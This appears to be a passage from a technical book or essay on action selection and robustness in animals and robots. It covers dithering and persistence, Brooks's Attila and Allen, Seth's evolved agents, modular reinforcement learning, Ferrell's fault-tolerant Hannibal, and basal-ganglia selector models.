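An animal can have consistent priorities at every moment and still behave incoherently in Brooks's sense. The simplest case is the "Two-Resource Problem", in which an animal has two needs and two places to satisfy them. *The Long-Term Efficacy of "Social Buffering" in Artificial Social Agents* describes this problem as a standard test of action selection.

Suppose an animal's food and water lie ten steps apart. Its hunger and thirst each grow by 1 per step. A bite takes one step and reduces hunger by 5, and a sip does the same for thirst. The animal always serves the larger need. It starts at the food with a hunger of 30 and a thirst of 28.

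| Moment | Steps so far | Hunger | Thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the food | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| After one bite | 1 | 26 | 29 |
| At the water | 11 | 36 | 39 |
| After one sip | 12 | 37 | 35 |
| Back at the food | 22 | 47 | 45 |

After one bite, thirst is the larger need, so the animal leaves for the water, where one sip makes hunger larger and it returns to the food. Each round trip adds 17 to both needs. If the animal dies when either need reaches 100, it dies of thirst after 92 steps, on its fifth trip to the water. It would have lasted 70 steps without eating or drinking.

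Researchers call this dithering. If the animal instead takes *n* bites and *n* sips on each round trip, the trip lasts 2*n* + 20 steps. Each need grows by that amount and falls by 5*n*, so the animal breaks even when

5*n* = 2*n* + 20

which gives *n* = 6.67. With six bites and six sips, both needs end each trip 2 points higher. With seven, they end it 1 point lower, and the animal can go on indefinitely. Its thirst reaches 45 on the first trip, just before it starts to drink, and never gets that high again.

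The dithering animal always attends to its most urgent need, so it meets Brooks's standard of salience at every step, but it fails on coherence and adequacy. The animal that stays for seven bites fails on salience when it keeps eating while its thirst is greater than its hunger, but it meets the other two standards and survives.

Switching is harmful here only because the animal has to walk between food and water. If they were one step apart, one bite per visit would be more than enough, and the animal could alternate all day without harm.

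### Persistence and its price

The usual remedy is persistence, one of Tyrrell's requirements. One way to provide it is hysteresis, or using different thresholds for starting and stopping. For example, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 avoids switching on and off every few seconds.

The animal could switch only when the other need exceeds the current one by more than a set margin. With a margin of 15, it takes four bites on its first visit and then settles into seven sips and seven bites per visit, which is just enough to keep both needs from rising over time. With a margin of 10, it settles into five of each, and both needs rise by 5 on every round trip until it dies. A margin of 90 is also fatal, because the animal stays at the food until its thirst is at least 91 and then dies during the ten-step walk to the water.

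The right margin therefore depends on the distance. A switching cost subtracts a fixed amount from the rival need for each step of the journey. At 1.5 points a step, the rival need must lead by 15 points before the animal walks ten steps, but by only 1.5 before it walks one. To apply this, the animal needs at least a rough idea of how far away the water is.

Some agents persist without any such rule. Tyrrell's animal did so because food looked more attractive from close by. Emergencies must still be able to interrupt an agent, whatever makes it persist.

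### Attila's hormones

Attila, a six-legged robot that Brooks's group built after Genghis, got its persistence from a system modelled on hormones. It was about as long as Genghis but had 23 actuators and 150 sensors. The group intended it to explore a planet for days without commands, recharging from sunlight and shutting itself down at night. When Brooks described the hormone system, the group had written only behaviours for walking and basic survival, such as sleeping when the battery voltage dropped and getting upright after a fall.

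In the neuroscientist Edward Kravitz's model of lobster behaviour, a hormone changes how the animal responds to what it senses rather than commanding a movement. Brooks built an artificial version in two stages.

The first stage is a set of conditions with labels such as "drowsiness" and "panic". Each has a level from 0 to 15. Any process in the controller can raise a level, and the contributions add up. By default, the level falls by one twelfth of a unit per second, so a condition at its maximum takes three minutes to reach zero. The second stage is a set of "releasers", with labels such as "adrenaline" and "sleepine". The controller calculates each releaser from the current levels of some conditions. Releasers can raise or lower a behaviour's activation, and the behaviour becomes active when its activation passes a threshold.

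In Brooks's example, a touch on the whiskers is much more likely to make the robot Attila "fearful" if it has been walking over rough ground. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rough ground has raised panic to 6 and that a touch adds 4. The panic level directly controls a retreat behaviour, which switches on at 8 and off at 5. The touch raises panic to 10, and the robot retreats for a minute while the level falls to 5. On smooth ground, the same touch raises panic only from 0 to 4, and the robot keeps walking.

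Attila's behaviours had some hysteresis of this kind, which the programmer could adjust. With a single threshold of 8, the retreat would end after 24 seconds, and a bump that added one unit could start it again. Brooks also damped the system so that it reacted less to rapid changes around the robot. A programmer could also reverse the decay above a chosen level, so that a condition sustained itself at its maximum.

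When a behaviour was switched off, some of its processes halted, while others could keep running with their outputs blocked. These continued to receive sensor data and update their stored values, so they were ready when the behaviour became active again.

Brooks considered the design decentralised, because any behaviour could excite a condition and each behaviour's activation determined whether it ran. Only the hormone levels were summed centrally. The hormones therefore made some behaviours more likely without choosing a single winner. Two incompatible behaviours could still be active together if the designer had set their thresholds badly. Attila's programming language compiled into a subsumption program with fixed priorities.

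According to Brooks, the system gave the robot coherence and salience, and added a few machine instructions per behaviour in each cycle. He does not compare how often Attila switched with and without the hormones. He expected the method to work only for a fairly small number of conditions and releasers, because the interactions among more of them would become unwieldy.

### Animals that do something irrelevant

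Animals don't always meet Brooks's standards either. When two conflicting behaviours would both be appropriate, an animal sometimes performs an unrelated third, which ethologists call a displacement activity. Two fighting cocks may stop and peck at the ground as if feeding, and a stickleback at the edge of its territory, torn between attacking a neighbour and fleeing, may start to dig as if building a nest. Brooks took such behaviour as a sign that "real creatures are by no means bug free".

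Ethologists have proposed disinhibition as one explanation. Suppose the tendencies to attack and to flee each have a strength of 0.8, and the tendency to feed has a strength of 0.3. Normally, either of the stronger tendencies would suppress feeding. But if attack and flight suppress each other completely, neither suppresses feeding, so the animal feeds even though that tendency is the weakest of the three.

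A simple drive model can't produce displacement activities, because it never selects a drive of 0.3 over two drives of 0.8. A network of modules that inhibit each other can, depending on the strength of the inhibition. Displacement activities are therefore some evidence that animals settle at least part of the competition by inhibition rather than by a single comparison. They are weaker evidence of a fault, since a few pecks at the ground may do little harm and give the situation time to change.

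### McFarland's argument

The ethologist David McFarland argued that competing tendencies should nevertheless add up to something like a single decision-maker. The argument runs as follows:

1. An animal's activities compete for the same body, so it has to choose between them.
2. The activities bring different kinds of benefit, such as food and safety, so the animal has to weigh these benefits against each other.
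3. It does so consistently. In the same state and the same surroundings, it makes the same choice. If it prefers eating to drinking and drinking to sleeping, it also prefers eating to sleeping, a property called transitivity.
4. Anyone can then assign numbers to its options so that it always chooses the option with the highest number.
5. The animal therefore behaves as if it were maximising one quantity.

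The fourth step is mathematical, and the proof is short for a finite list of options. Each option gets a score equal to the number of others that the animal ranks below it. If the animal prefers eating to drinking, then by transitivity everything it ranks below drinking also ranks below eating. Drinking itself ranks below eating too, so eating scores higher. If the preferences form a cycle, such as eating over drinking, drinking over sleeping and sleeping over eating, no scores can match them, because eating would need a higher score than itself.

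McFarland also distinguished the quantity that an individual animal maximises from the one that would best serve its survival and reproduction. Natural selection should bring the two closer, but an animal in unfamiliar surroundings may consistently maximise the wrong quantity.

#### Whether choosing requires a common scale

Many researchers have made a claim like the second premise. Spurrett, in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, notes that scientists in several fields think that an agent must, or does, represent the values of its options on one scale. They disagree about whether pleasure, biological fitness, reward, utility or something else determines an option's place on that scale. The neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav made a recent version of the claim in a talk that Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026) summarises. Shenhav accepts that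 people value wine and food along different dimensions, but argues that all these dimensions must share one value code, because otherwise the brain would need either a little person inside it to arbitrate or a set of conditions that are very hard to meet.

Allen is a counterexample to the most general form of the claim, because it chose between exploring and wandering by fixed rank, without measuring the worth of either. A common scale becomes useful when the right choice depends on amounts, as it did for the starving zebra.

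McFarland's conclusion does not depend on the second premise, because consistent choices are enough to derive the numbers in step 4, whatever produces those choices. An observer could assign numbers to Allen's options even if its circuits contained none of them.

#### Whether animals are consistent

Some direct evidence supports the third premise. In *Smarter than humans*, Schultz, Stauffer and colleagues report that monkeys can rank any two options in simple economic tests, so their choices are complete, and that these choices are also transitive. The signals of dopamine neurons, which respond to reward, are transitive too. This suggests that part of the monkey's brain represents value on a common scale. But the tests are deliberately simple, and they don't establish that a monkey is equally consistent when it chooses between feeding, fleeing and finding a mate.

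The phrase "in the same state" is harder to interpret. Suppose the animal with a margin of 15 is halfway between food and water, with a hunger of 40 and a thirst of 45. It will continue toward whichever one it was already approaching. It can therefore make opposite choices with the same needs and in the same position. These choices are consistent only if its current activity counts as part of its state.

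*Why Subagents?*, an essay on agents made of parts, makes the same point about financial markets. A market's holdings depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on the past path of prices. Two markets can therefore face the same prices today and hold different assets. Economists say such a market has no representative agent, because no single trader with fixed preferences over the visible quantities would behave like it. The essay adds that an observer can always remove the inconsistency by splitting one state into two according to how the system reached it.

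Adding hidden states preserves McFarland's conclusion but removes much of its content. If an observer can add them without limit, every predictable animal maximises something, even one that dithers until it dies. The argument is testable only if researchers specify beforehand which parts of the animal's state count.

Choices can also look inconsistent because the observer has left out part of the situation. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* summarises an article in *Biology Letters* on animals whose choice between two options changes when a third is present. The third option can carry information. A second rich patch of food, for instance, may indicate that food is plentiful and that the animal can safely wait for something better.

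In *On the relations between behaviour, mechanism, and environment*, Seth (2000) found with simulated foragers that whether an animal's behaviour makes sense can also depend on other animals. Suppose 90 animals share two patches, one twice as rich as the other. If every animal in a patch gets an equal share, 60 should feed at the richer patch and 30 at the poorer one, because then none can gain by moving. An animal that spends two thirds of its time at the richer patch fits this pattern. If it is tested alone, it will waste a third of its time at the poorer patch, although the same habit makes sense in a group.

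### Choosing without a selector

McFarland concludes only that the animal behaves "as if" it were maximising something. Seth had shown earlier that such behaviour might require little machinery. The simulated agents in *Evolving action selection and selective attention without action, attention, or selection* (Seth, 1998) had no behaviours inside them and no mechanism for choosing.

Each agent has two wheels and two batteries. One battery recharges when the agent touches food, the other when it touches water. Both start at 200 and lose 1 per time step, and the agent dies if both are empty or if it touches a trap. Each side of its body has three sensors, which measure the distance to the nearest food, water and trap respectively. Three links run from every sensor to the wheel on the same side. Each link converts the sensor's reading into a push forward or backward, and the sum of the pushes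 sets the wheel's speed. All 18 links operate all the time, and none is connected to another.

The batteries influence the choice by changing what a link does with its reading. Seth, in *The Ecology of Action Selection*, gives the formulas. If *s* is the link's original output and *B* is the level of one of the batteries, then

*s*′ = *s* + γ*B*/2

*s*″ = *s*′ × [1 + α(*B* − 100)/100]

where γ and α are fixed for each link and *s*″ is the final output. Take an output of 40, with γ = −0.5 and α = 0.2. When the battery is full, the link pushes the wheel backward with a strength of 12. When the battery is down to 50, the same reading pushes the wheel forward with a strength of about 25. An agent can therefore be drawn toward food or indifferent to it without ever comparing hunger with thirst.

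Seth did not design the links by hand. A genetic algorithm began with 100 random agents and bred from those with the highest average battery levels over lives of up to 800 steps. Successful agents appeared after about 200 generations. Seth then tested one of the best from a later generation against a list of requirements based partly on Tyrrell's:

- Persistence. The agent started between a group of three food items and a group of three water items, with both batteries at 100. It collected all the food and then went back for all the water.
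- Opportunism. On its way to water, it turned aside for extra food close to its path. The farther away Seth put the food, the less often it did so.
- Interruption. When a trap appeared in front of it, it steered around the trap and still reached the food beyond. It hit the trap more often when its batteries were low, as if hunger had made it careless.
- Priorities. Between food and water at equal distances, it went to the one it needed more. If that one was much farther away, it went to the other.

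The links also don't divide neatly into one set for each need. Of the three links from the food sensor, some responded to the food battery and others to the water battery, and the same was true of the links from the water and trap sensors. No part of the agent corresponds to drinking, even though an observer would describe it as deciding to drink. This is why the paper claims that no "actions" are "selected" in the model.

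This is a good counterexample to the claim that orderly behaviour implies a selector. It is less damaging to McFarland's conclusion, which was not about mechanism. The agents' consistency also comes from a single quantity, because the genetic algorithm scored each agent by the sum of its two battery levels, which put the common scale in the scoring of the population rather than in the individual agent.

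The task also made it easier to do without a selector. The agent only moves, and adding the pushes at its wheels is a form of command fusion. It feeds by touching things, so it never has to choose between incompatible acts such as drinking and standing still. One touch fills a battery completely, whereas the dithering animal had to stay for seven bites. Seth offered the model as proof that such agents are possible and did not claim it was the best way to control a robot. Prescott's *Forced moves or good tricks in design space?* surveys how the brain's selection mechanisms evolved and addresses the separate question of whether larger brains need a dedicated selector.

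### Adding up what the modules have learned

A designer can also deliberately build an agent from modules so that it maximises one quantity. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) give each module its own rewards and let it learn the value of every action. A central arbitrator adds the modules' values and takes the action with the highest total. Whether the agent then maximises its total reward depends on what each module assumes about the future.

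*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the danger with an agent that can leave through either of two exits or stay where it is. Suppose module A gets a reward of 1 at exit A, module B gets the same at exit B, and leaving ends the task. With a discount of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Each module uses Q-learning, so it values an action as if it will control the agent from the next step on, as the modules of Humphrys's house robot do.

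| | Exit A | Exit B | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Module B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

Each of the two modules assigns waiting a value of 0.9 because it assumes the agent will leave by that module's exit on the next step. The agent can't leave by both exits, but the arbitrator adds the two values and selects waiting. Nothing has changed at the next step, so the arbitrator selects waiting again, and the agent never moves.

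The agent gets stuck because waiting scores higher than either exit. This resembles the old story of the donkey that starves because it is equally hungry and thirsty, but the agent's problem doesn't depend on a tie. If exit A were worth 3 and exit B were worth 1, waiting would score 3.6 and still beat exit A, so choosing at random between equally good actions wouldn't help. With two equal exits, the agent gets stuck at any discount above 0.5.

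The agent maximises a single total at every step, but its two goals interfere so badly that neither succeeds, so it fails the second half of Brooks's definition of coherence. Humphrys's W-learning would avoid this problem because neither module proposes waiting. His purer rule, which minimises the worst individual loss, would get stuck because each module appears to lose only 0.1 by waiting.

#### Learning from the policy the agent follows

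Russell and Zimdars proved that the agent as a whole learns the best possible policy if each module uses a different learning rule, called Sarsa. After an action *a* in situation *x* leads to situation *x*′, the two rules move module *i*'s value toward different targets:

Q-learning: *r*ᵢ + γ maxₐ′ *Q*ᵢ(*x*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r*ᵢ + γ*Q*ᵢ(*x*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

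Here *r*ᵢ is the module's reward and γ is now the discount. A Q-learning module assumes that it will control the next action, while a Sarsa module learns from what the arbitrator does. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the Q-learning module's mistaken assumption the "illusion of control".

If the two modules at the exits switch to Sarsa, they gradually stop overestimating the value of waiting. After the agent waits, its next action is to wait again, which is worth 0.9 to each module. Each module therefore lowers its value for waiting to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, assuming that it moves all the way to its target, and the total falls to 1.62. The total falls by another tenth with each further wait. After six updates in all, it is 0.96, which is less than the value of 1 for taking either exit, so the agent leaves.

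Suppose the agent leaves by exit A. On later attempts, module A learns that waiting is worth 0.9, because exit A comes next, and module B learns that waiting is worth nothing. The total for waiting is now 0.9, so the agent leaves at once. Module B never gets its reward, but no policy could have earned both rewards.

The proof uses the fact that when all the modules evaluate the same future course of action, their values add up to the true total value, because their separate rewards add up to the agent's total reward. If each module instead evaluates the course of action that is best for it, the arbitrator adds up the best outcomes of different futures. That sum is never lower than the best total any single future can achieve, and it is too high whenever no one course of action is best for every module. At the exits, the sum was 2 but the best achievable total was 1.

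#### A test in a maze

The same fault appears when an agent moves around. Laroche and colleagues consider an agent with fruit two squares away to the north, east and west, and a wall to the south. Each fruit has its own module. A step toward one fruit is a step away from the other two, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it scores 2.36. Bumping into the wall leaves all three distances unchanged and scores 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall forever.

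Laroche and colleagues also tested the learning rules in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, with one module for each of 75 possible fruit positions. Eating a fruit earned 1 point and touching a ghost lost 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close if each module's estimates were based on that module choosing every later action. When the estimates were based on the modules' combined policy instead, Pac-Boy played almost perfectly, though it had some trouble with the last few fruits.

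Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 also ended the paralysis. Later rewards then counted for so little that the modules no longer favored waiting, and Pac-Boy played nearly as well as possible by going to the closest fruit. But distant fruit became almost worthless, and when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the modules could no longer detect that fruit reliably. The modules that predicted the combined policy did better, even when the noise had a hundred times the variance.

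Sarsa could in principle stop dithering too. If each module's reward fell as its need grew, the modules would learn that leaving the food after one bite leads to a long walk and greater needs, and the agent should learn to stay without any added margin. But every module would have to take account of both needs and the animal's position. The guarantee holds when each module has access to the full situation, and a thirst module that ignores hunger can't predict when the arbitrator will choose to eat. Russell and Zimdars found that modules could sometimes manage with much less information. Laroche and colleagues gave their fruit modules only Pac-Boy's position and whether one fruit was still there. This removed the guarantee, but learning still settled down every time in their experiments.

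Correct values also make the modules less independent. A Q-learning module can learn what an exit is worth to it without information about the other modules, but a Sarsa module learns what the exit is worth given how the whole agent behaves. When a designer adds a Sarsa module or changes the rewards of an existing one, the values learned by all the others may be wrong until they relearn them.

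## Robustness: what happens when a part fails

Modules also change when wires break, sensors drift or processors stop. Brooks wanted his robot Allen to survive such faults, and in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* he argued that layers would help. A higher layer can override a lower one only by sending it a signal, so if the higher layer stops sending signals, the robot still does something sensible, "albeit at a lower level of competence".

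Brooks reports no tests of part failure on Allen, but he describes the wiring in enough detail to trace the effects of four kinds of fault. His argument for robustness covers a higher layer that goes silent and most lost messages, but not a layer that keeps sending wrong commands or a sensor that misleads the lowest layer.

### Four faults in Allen's wiring

If Pathplan, in layer 2, stops producing output, its last suppression soon expires, Wander's random headings reach Avoid again, and the robot wanders. If Avoid, in layer 1, also stops, Runaway's commands reach the motors, so the robot stands in open space and moves away from anything that comes close. As Brooks claimed, each failure leaves a robot that he had already built and debugged.

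Layer 0 has no layer beneath it to take over when a part fails. If Feelforce stops sending output, Runaway has no force to compare with its threshold and Avoid doesn't receive the force it needs, so neither sends a command and the robot stands still. If Collide stops sending output, the robot keeps moving, but nothing halts it when a person steps in front. This failure is more dangerous, and no other module can detect it, because Collide also sends nothing when there is no obstacle.

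A layer can also fail in part. If Look stops working but Whenlook does not, Whenlook will still inhibit Wander for a search that never produces a goal. If each inhibition lasts long enough to block Wander's next heading, the robot may stay where it is, even though layers 0 and 1 work correctly.

A module that sends wrong commands does more harm than one that sends none. If a fault makes Avoid send "drive straight ahead" once a second, Runaway never gets a command through, because in the 1985 code each command from Avoid blocks Runaway for 1.5 seconds. Collide can still stop the robot in front of a wall, because its wire runs directly to Forward, but the robot can no longer move out of the way of someone who approaches from the side. A faulty Pathplan would do less harm. Its headings pass through Avoid, which adds a push away from nearby obstacles, so the robot would go to the wrong place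 without hitting much on the way. In both cases the faulty module stays in charge for as long as it keeps sending, because of the same rule that makes a silent module harmless.

The third fault is a sensor that gives false readings. Collide and Feelforce both use the sonar map, and Runaway and Avoid both depend on Feelforce. When a sonar beam glances off an angled wall, as in Gat's example, the map shows open space. Collide then sends no halt signal, Feelforce calculates no push, and Avoid leaves the heading unchanged. The safeguards all fail together because they all depend on the sonar map. Layer 2 can't help, since its corridor finder uses the same sonars and might well choose the undetected wall as its next destination.

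Brooks expected sensors to fail. He pointed out that pigeons have more than four independent senses of direction, and he planned to give Allen feelers that would detect objects at ground level about six inches beyond its base. Touch would have given layer 0 a second source of information that reflections don't affect. Gat preferred to have the robot remember the wall, but thought any memory in the modules closest to the motors should expire after a fixed time, to limit the harm a mistaken one could do.

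Losing a message usually does little harm in Allen. A missing sonar map, for instance, delays the robot's reaction by about a second. Losing a message that signals a single event can do more harm. If a loose connection dropped the signal that Forward sends to reset Turn after a movement, Turn would keep ignoring commands. Forward would then have no further movements to trigger a second reset. The 1986 description mentions no time limit that would free Turn.

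### Modules that detect their own failures

To handle such faults, Gat proposed that the programs closest to the motors should "fail cognizantly". Engineers can't design programs that never fail on a real robot, but they can try to design programs that always detect when they have failed, so that another part of the controller can respond. Allen had a crude version of this in Whenlook, which got the robot away from a wall by reacting when it stood still, but would not react if the robot was driving steadily toward a wall that the sonars had missed.

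Gat's demand is hard to meet for that kind of fault because Collide receives the same empty map whether the room is empty or the sonar has missed the wall. To detect the error, the robot needs something to compare the reading with.

Cynthia Ferrell, a student of Brooks's at MIT who later published as Cynthia Breazeal, describes the six-legged robot Hannibal in *Robust Agent Control of an Autonomous Robot with Many Sensors and Actuators*. Hannibal weighed about 6 pounds and had more than 100 sensors, and about 1,500 small processes controlled it in the subsumption style. The laboratory built it to study rovers for other planets, where nobody could repair them. One of its sensors failed about every two weeks and one of its motors about every three months. The moving joints broke wires, clamps worked loose, and motor shafts snapped.

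Ferrell separates robustness from fault tolerance. A controller is robust if it still behaves reasonably after losing a part, and fault-tolerant if it detects the loss and adjusts to it. Brooks's argument about silent layers concerns only robustness in this sense.

#### Pain levels

Hannibal had no map of the ground, so it checked its sensors against the program for its own leg movements. As a leg steps down, for example, the readings from a healthy sensor should pass through a beginning, a middle and an end, in that order and within a certain time. Each sensor had its own process to check this. A second check compared the sensors on the same leg. Ten times a second, each sensor's readings counted as a vote for the stage of the step the leg had reached, and the controller accepted the physically possible stage with the most votes.

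Each sensor had a number that Ferrell called its pain level. It rose whenever the sensor failed one of these checks and fell whenever it passed. A single bad reading therefore made little difference, but a broken sensor's pain level soon crossed a threshold, and the controller started ignoring it. If somebody repaired the sensor, its pain level fell again and the controller went back to using it.

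Hannibal detected whether a foot was on the ground by combining three sensors that measured the angle of the shoulder joint, the compression of the ankle and the vertical force on the leg. If the force sensor's wire broke, the other two could still detect contact. With only the shoulder sensor left, the controller had to wait until the leg had stopped moving, so Hannibal walked more slowly but still placed its feet reliably. Other processes corrected for drift by updating each sensor's normal range as the robot walked.

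When a shoulder motor broke, the leg no longer moved as programmed, so all three sensors seemed to fail at once. The controller then stopped using the leg, locked its motors with the foot resting on the ground, and changed to a slow gait that is stable on the remaining legs. The resting foot mattered because Hannibal would have been on the verge of falling over with a leg removed entirely. The controller tried the leg again from time to time.

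#### Why not switch strategies?

Ferrell considered a simpler approach by David Payton and colleagues, in which a robot tries another strategy when the current one performs badly. Their example is an unmanned submarine that has to stay off the sea floor. It can tilt upward with its fins, shift its ballast, make itself more buoyant or reverse its propeller. If the fins are broken, it will come too close to the bottom, detect that its strategy is performing badly and shift its ballast instead.

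This requires no diagnosis, but the robot reacts only after it performs badly. Ferrell objected that a walking robot with a failed hole detector might have to walk off a cliff before its controller responded. The submarine's strategies were also all vulnerable to a fault in the altitude sensor, because the programs that triggered them all used it. Allen's safeguards similarly depended on its sonars.

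#### The faults Ferrell introduced

Ferrell tested the system while Hannibal walked over flat ground with holes and cliffs. She cut off sensors by disconnecting their power, ground or output wires, shifted their calibration by changing a reference voltage, and disconnected motors. The shaft of a shoulder motor also sheared off accidentally once. She disabled the sensors individually, together, and one after another in different orders.

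Hannibal recovered from all these kinds of fault. It took less than one step cycle to detect and compensate for a fault that affected only sensing in one leg, and up to two cycles when it had to stop using the leg. It also coped when the small processor on a leg failed, because every sensor on that leg then seemed broken and the controller stopped using the leg.

These are good results for real hardware, and they include the false sensor readings that Brooks leaves out of his argument. But Ferrell introduced faults only on the left front leg, and she does not report the number of trials. The checks also relied on familiar ground, so in mud a healthy sensor might produce readings that looked like a fault. The vote can also go wrong if most of the sensors on a leg fail in the same way, because the working sensor is then in the minority.

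Ferrell estimated that the code for the extra protection took as much space as all the code for walking and rough ground combined. She didn't try to handle software faults, which she considered much rarer, so a process that kept sending wrong commands could still do what the faulty Avoid does in the example above. Although Hannibal's 1,500 processes had no central planner, they all ran on one master processor, and a failure there would have stopped them all.

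Later robots have used both approaches that Ferrell compared. Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Recovers Instinctively* describes a six-legged robot with a library of about 13,000 walking patterns, which a workstation took two weeks to calculate. After a failure, the robot tried patterns from the library until one worked, usually within a minute. In some cases it ended up hopping. Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) used diagnosis instead. They trained a detector to recognise a damaged leg from a four-legged robot's internal sensors, so that the robot's controller can choose a suitable three-legged gait.

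### Is a central selector a weak point?

If a central selector fails, the agent may lose all its functions at once. The same is true of Hannibal's master processor, although a central selector need not be a single piece of hardware.

Redgrave and colleagues nevertheless argued that large nervous systems should have a central selector, because it saves wiring. For 20 modules, their formulas give 380 links with mutual inhibition and 40 with a central switch. Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so evolution should favour the design with fewer links if both choose actions equally well.

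This argument is about the number of links each design needs, and it bears on robustness only indirectly. If each link has a 1 percent chance of breaking, on average 3.8 links will break in the network of mutual inhibition and 0.4 in the central design. Faults in the central design are fewer but can be more serious. If module A's link to module B breaks in the network, A can no longer inhibit B, so B will tend to win when the two compete, but contests between other modules go on as before. If A's link to a central switch breaks, A can never win, and if the switch itself fails, every module is affected.

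Neither the network nor a central switch protects the agent from a module that is stuck at full strength. The module suppresses all its rivals in the network, and a central switch selects it every time. Spreading the decision over many links removes the single point of failure, but it doesn't help distinguish a real emergency from a broken module.

#### The basal ganglia as a switch

Redgrave and colleagues consider the basal ganglia the brain's central switch. The output cells of the basal ganglia are always active and inhibit the parts of the brain that produce movement. To select an action, the basal ganglia lift this inhibition for that action and maintain or increase it for the others.

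In the group's computer model, each behaviour has its own channel, whose input is its salience, a single number for how strongly the animal's needs and surroundings support that behaviour. Salience excites cells in the striatum, the input structure, and some of these inhibit the output cells of their own channel, which releases the brake. Another structure, the subthalamic nucleus, excites the output cells of all the channels, which presses every brake harder. Only the channel with the highest salience gets enough inhibition from the striatum to overcome this general excitation.

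Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, used the model to control a small wheeled robot with a gripper. The task imitates a hungry rat in an unfamiliar arena, which first keeps to the walls and later comes out to fetch food. The robot has five behaviours: looking for a wall, following a wall, looking for a cylinder (the food), picking one up, and putting it down in a lit corner (the nest). A "fear" variable falls with time, and a "hunger" variable rises until the robot delivers a cylinder.

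If *y* is the output of a behaviour's channel, the controller multiplies that behaviour's motor commands by

*e* = 1 − *y*/*c*

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here *c* is the output when no behaviour has any salience, which is 0.169 in this model. An output of 0.169 blocks the behaviour completely, an output of 0.05 lets through about 70 percent of its command, and an output of 0 lets through all of it. The robot adds up whatever gets through.

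The formula implies two ways the selector could fail. If the striatum stopped working, every output would stay high, every *e* would be 0, and the robot would never move, even though all its behaviours were intact. If the output cells stopped working, every *e* would be 1, and all five behaviours would drive the wheels and gripper at once.

#### Too little dopamine, or too much

Prescott and colleagues tested milder versions of both failures by changing the level of simulated dopamine, λ. Real dopamine affects two groups of cells in the striatum in opposite ways. The model multiplies the input to the first group, which lifts the inhibition on behaviours, by 1 + λ, and the input to the second, which helps to maintain that inhibition, by 1 − λ. A higher λ therefore makes behaviours easier to select. The researchers were interested in dopamine because disorders such as Parkinson's disease involve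 abnormal dopamine signalling.

*Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* first reports tests of the model without the robot, using 500,000 contests between two behaviours across 50 dopamine levels and a full range of saliences. When the dopamine level, λ, was between 0.2 and 0.3, more than 75 percent of contests ended cleanly, with one behaviour fully released and the other fully blocked. Below 0.2, the share of clean results fell steeply to zero, and most winners were only partly released. Above 0.3, it fell more slowly, to 55 percent, as some losing behaviours were no longer fully blocked.

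They then gave the robot 30 two-minute trials in each of these three ranges. In a longer demonstration run with λ at 0.20, it had kept to the walls at first and later collected cylinders in an orderly sequence. As dopamine fell, the robot slowed down, and at low levels it could not start to move. Stronger sensory input or stronger needs partly relieved this. With too much dopamine, movements from losing behaviours distorted the robot's actions, and it could also switch behaviours more often. At either extreme, its actions could fail to form useful sequences, which sometimes left it in what Prescott and colleagues call a "behavioral trap".

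The faster switching fits how the model behaved on its own. It normally tends to keep the current winner, and in some contests a rival needed 176 percent of the winner's salience to take over. High dopamine combined with strong inputs weakened this persistence, so rivals could interrupt more easily.

These experiments partly support the worry about central selectors. A single wrong setting disturbed all the robot's behaviours, though the behaviours themselves were intact, and Allen had no single setting that could do this. But the selector failed gradually. The robot slowed before it stopped, and a strong enough need could still get it moving. Prescott and colleagues changed the setting without removing any part of the selector, so the experiments don't show what a robot could do without its selector.

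### Animals that lose the centre

Animal experiments provide better evidence on that question. *Is there an integrative center in the vertebrate brain-stem* (Humphries, Gurney and Prescott, 2005) reviews studies of rats whose forebrain, including most of the basal ganglia, had been removed or disconnected. These rats could still groom, walk and feed in a coordinated way, and they still fled or defended themselves when threatened. Newborn rats lap and swallow by their third day, before their basal ganglia are connected. Some part of the brainstem must therefore be able to select actions too, at least from a limited set.

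This resembles Brooks's argument about layers, except that here researchers actually removed the upper part. An animal that loses its main selector still has a simpler one underneath, which suggests that a central selector is most dangerous when it is the only one.

Humphries and colleagues think the lower selector is the reticular formation, a column of cells in the core of the brainstem. They rebuilt Kilmer, McCulloch and Blum's 1969 model of it, in which no single part makes the choice. Twelve modules each receive different sensory estimates of how suitable each action is. They then exchange estimates, gradually giving more weight to each other's, and the model selects an action when about five sixths of the modules agree on it.

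In 1997, Kilmer reported that a revised version always reached agreement within 30 steps. When Humphries and colleagues ran it 10,000 times, it failed to do so in 1,501 runs. Some versions still worked well at controlling a robot that had to survive, but only if the modules received suitable combinations of sensor inputs. A selector of this kind can presumably lose a module or two and still decide, though Humphries and colleagues designed their experiments to test selection rather than tolerance to damage.

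Damage can also leave an agent active but badly organised. *Executive attention, task selection and attention-based learning* (Garforth, McHale and Meehan, 2006) describes a simulated robot with a supervisor that can override its automatic choice of action. The supervisor only raises or lowers the strength of competing actions, so the robot can still choose actions automatically without it. When the researchers disabled parts of this system, the robot's errors resembled those of people with disorders of executive attention, the ability to keep to an intended task despite distractions.

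#### Why brains may have become centralised

Prescott looked to evolution for evidence of whether central selectors were a "forced move", a solution that strong constraints impose on any successful design. Some simple animals seem able to do without one. The jellyfish *Aurelia*, for example, has one network of nerves for swimming and another for feeding, with few connections between them. The swimming network has eight clusters of nerve cells around the edge of the body, and each can produce the swimming rhythm even when isolated from the rest. Activity in the feeding network can slow or speed up this rhythm. Prescott compares the arrangement to a behaviour-based robot.

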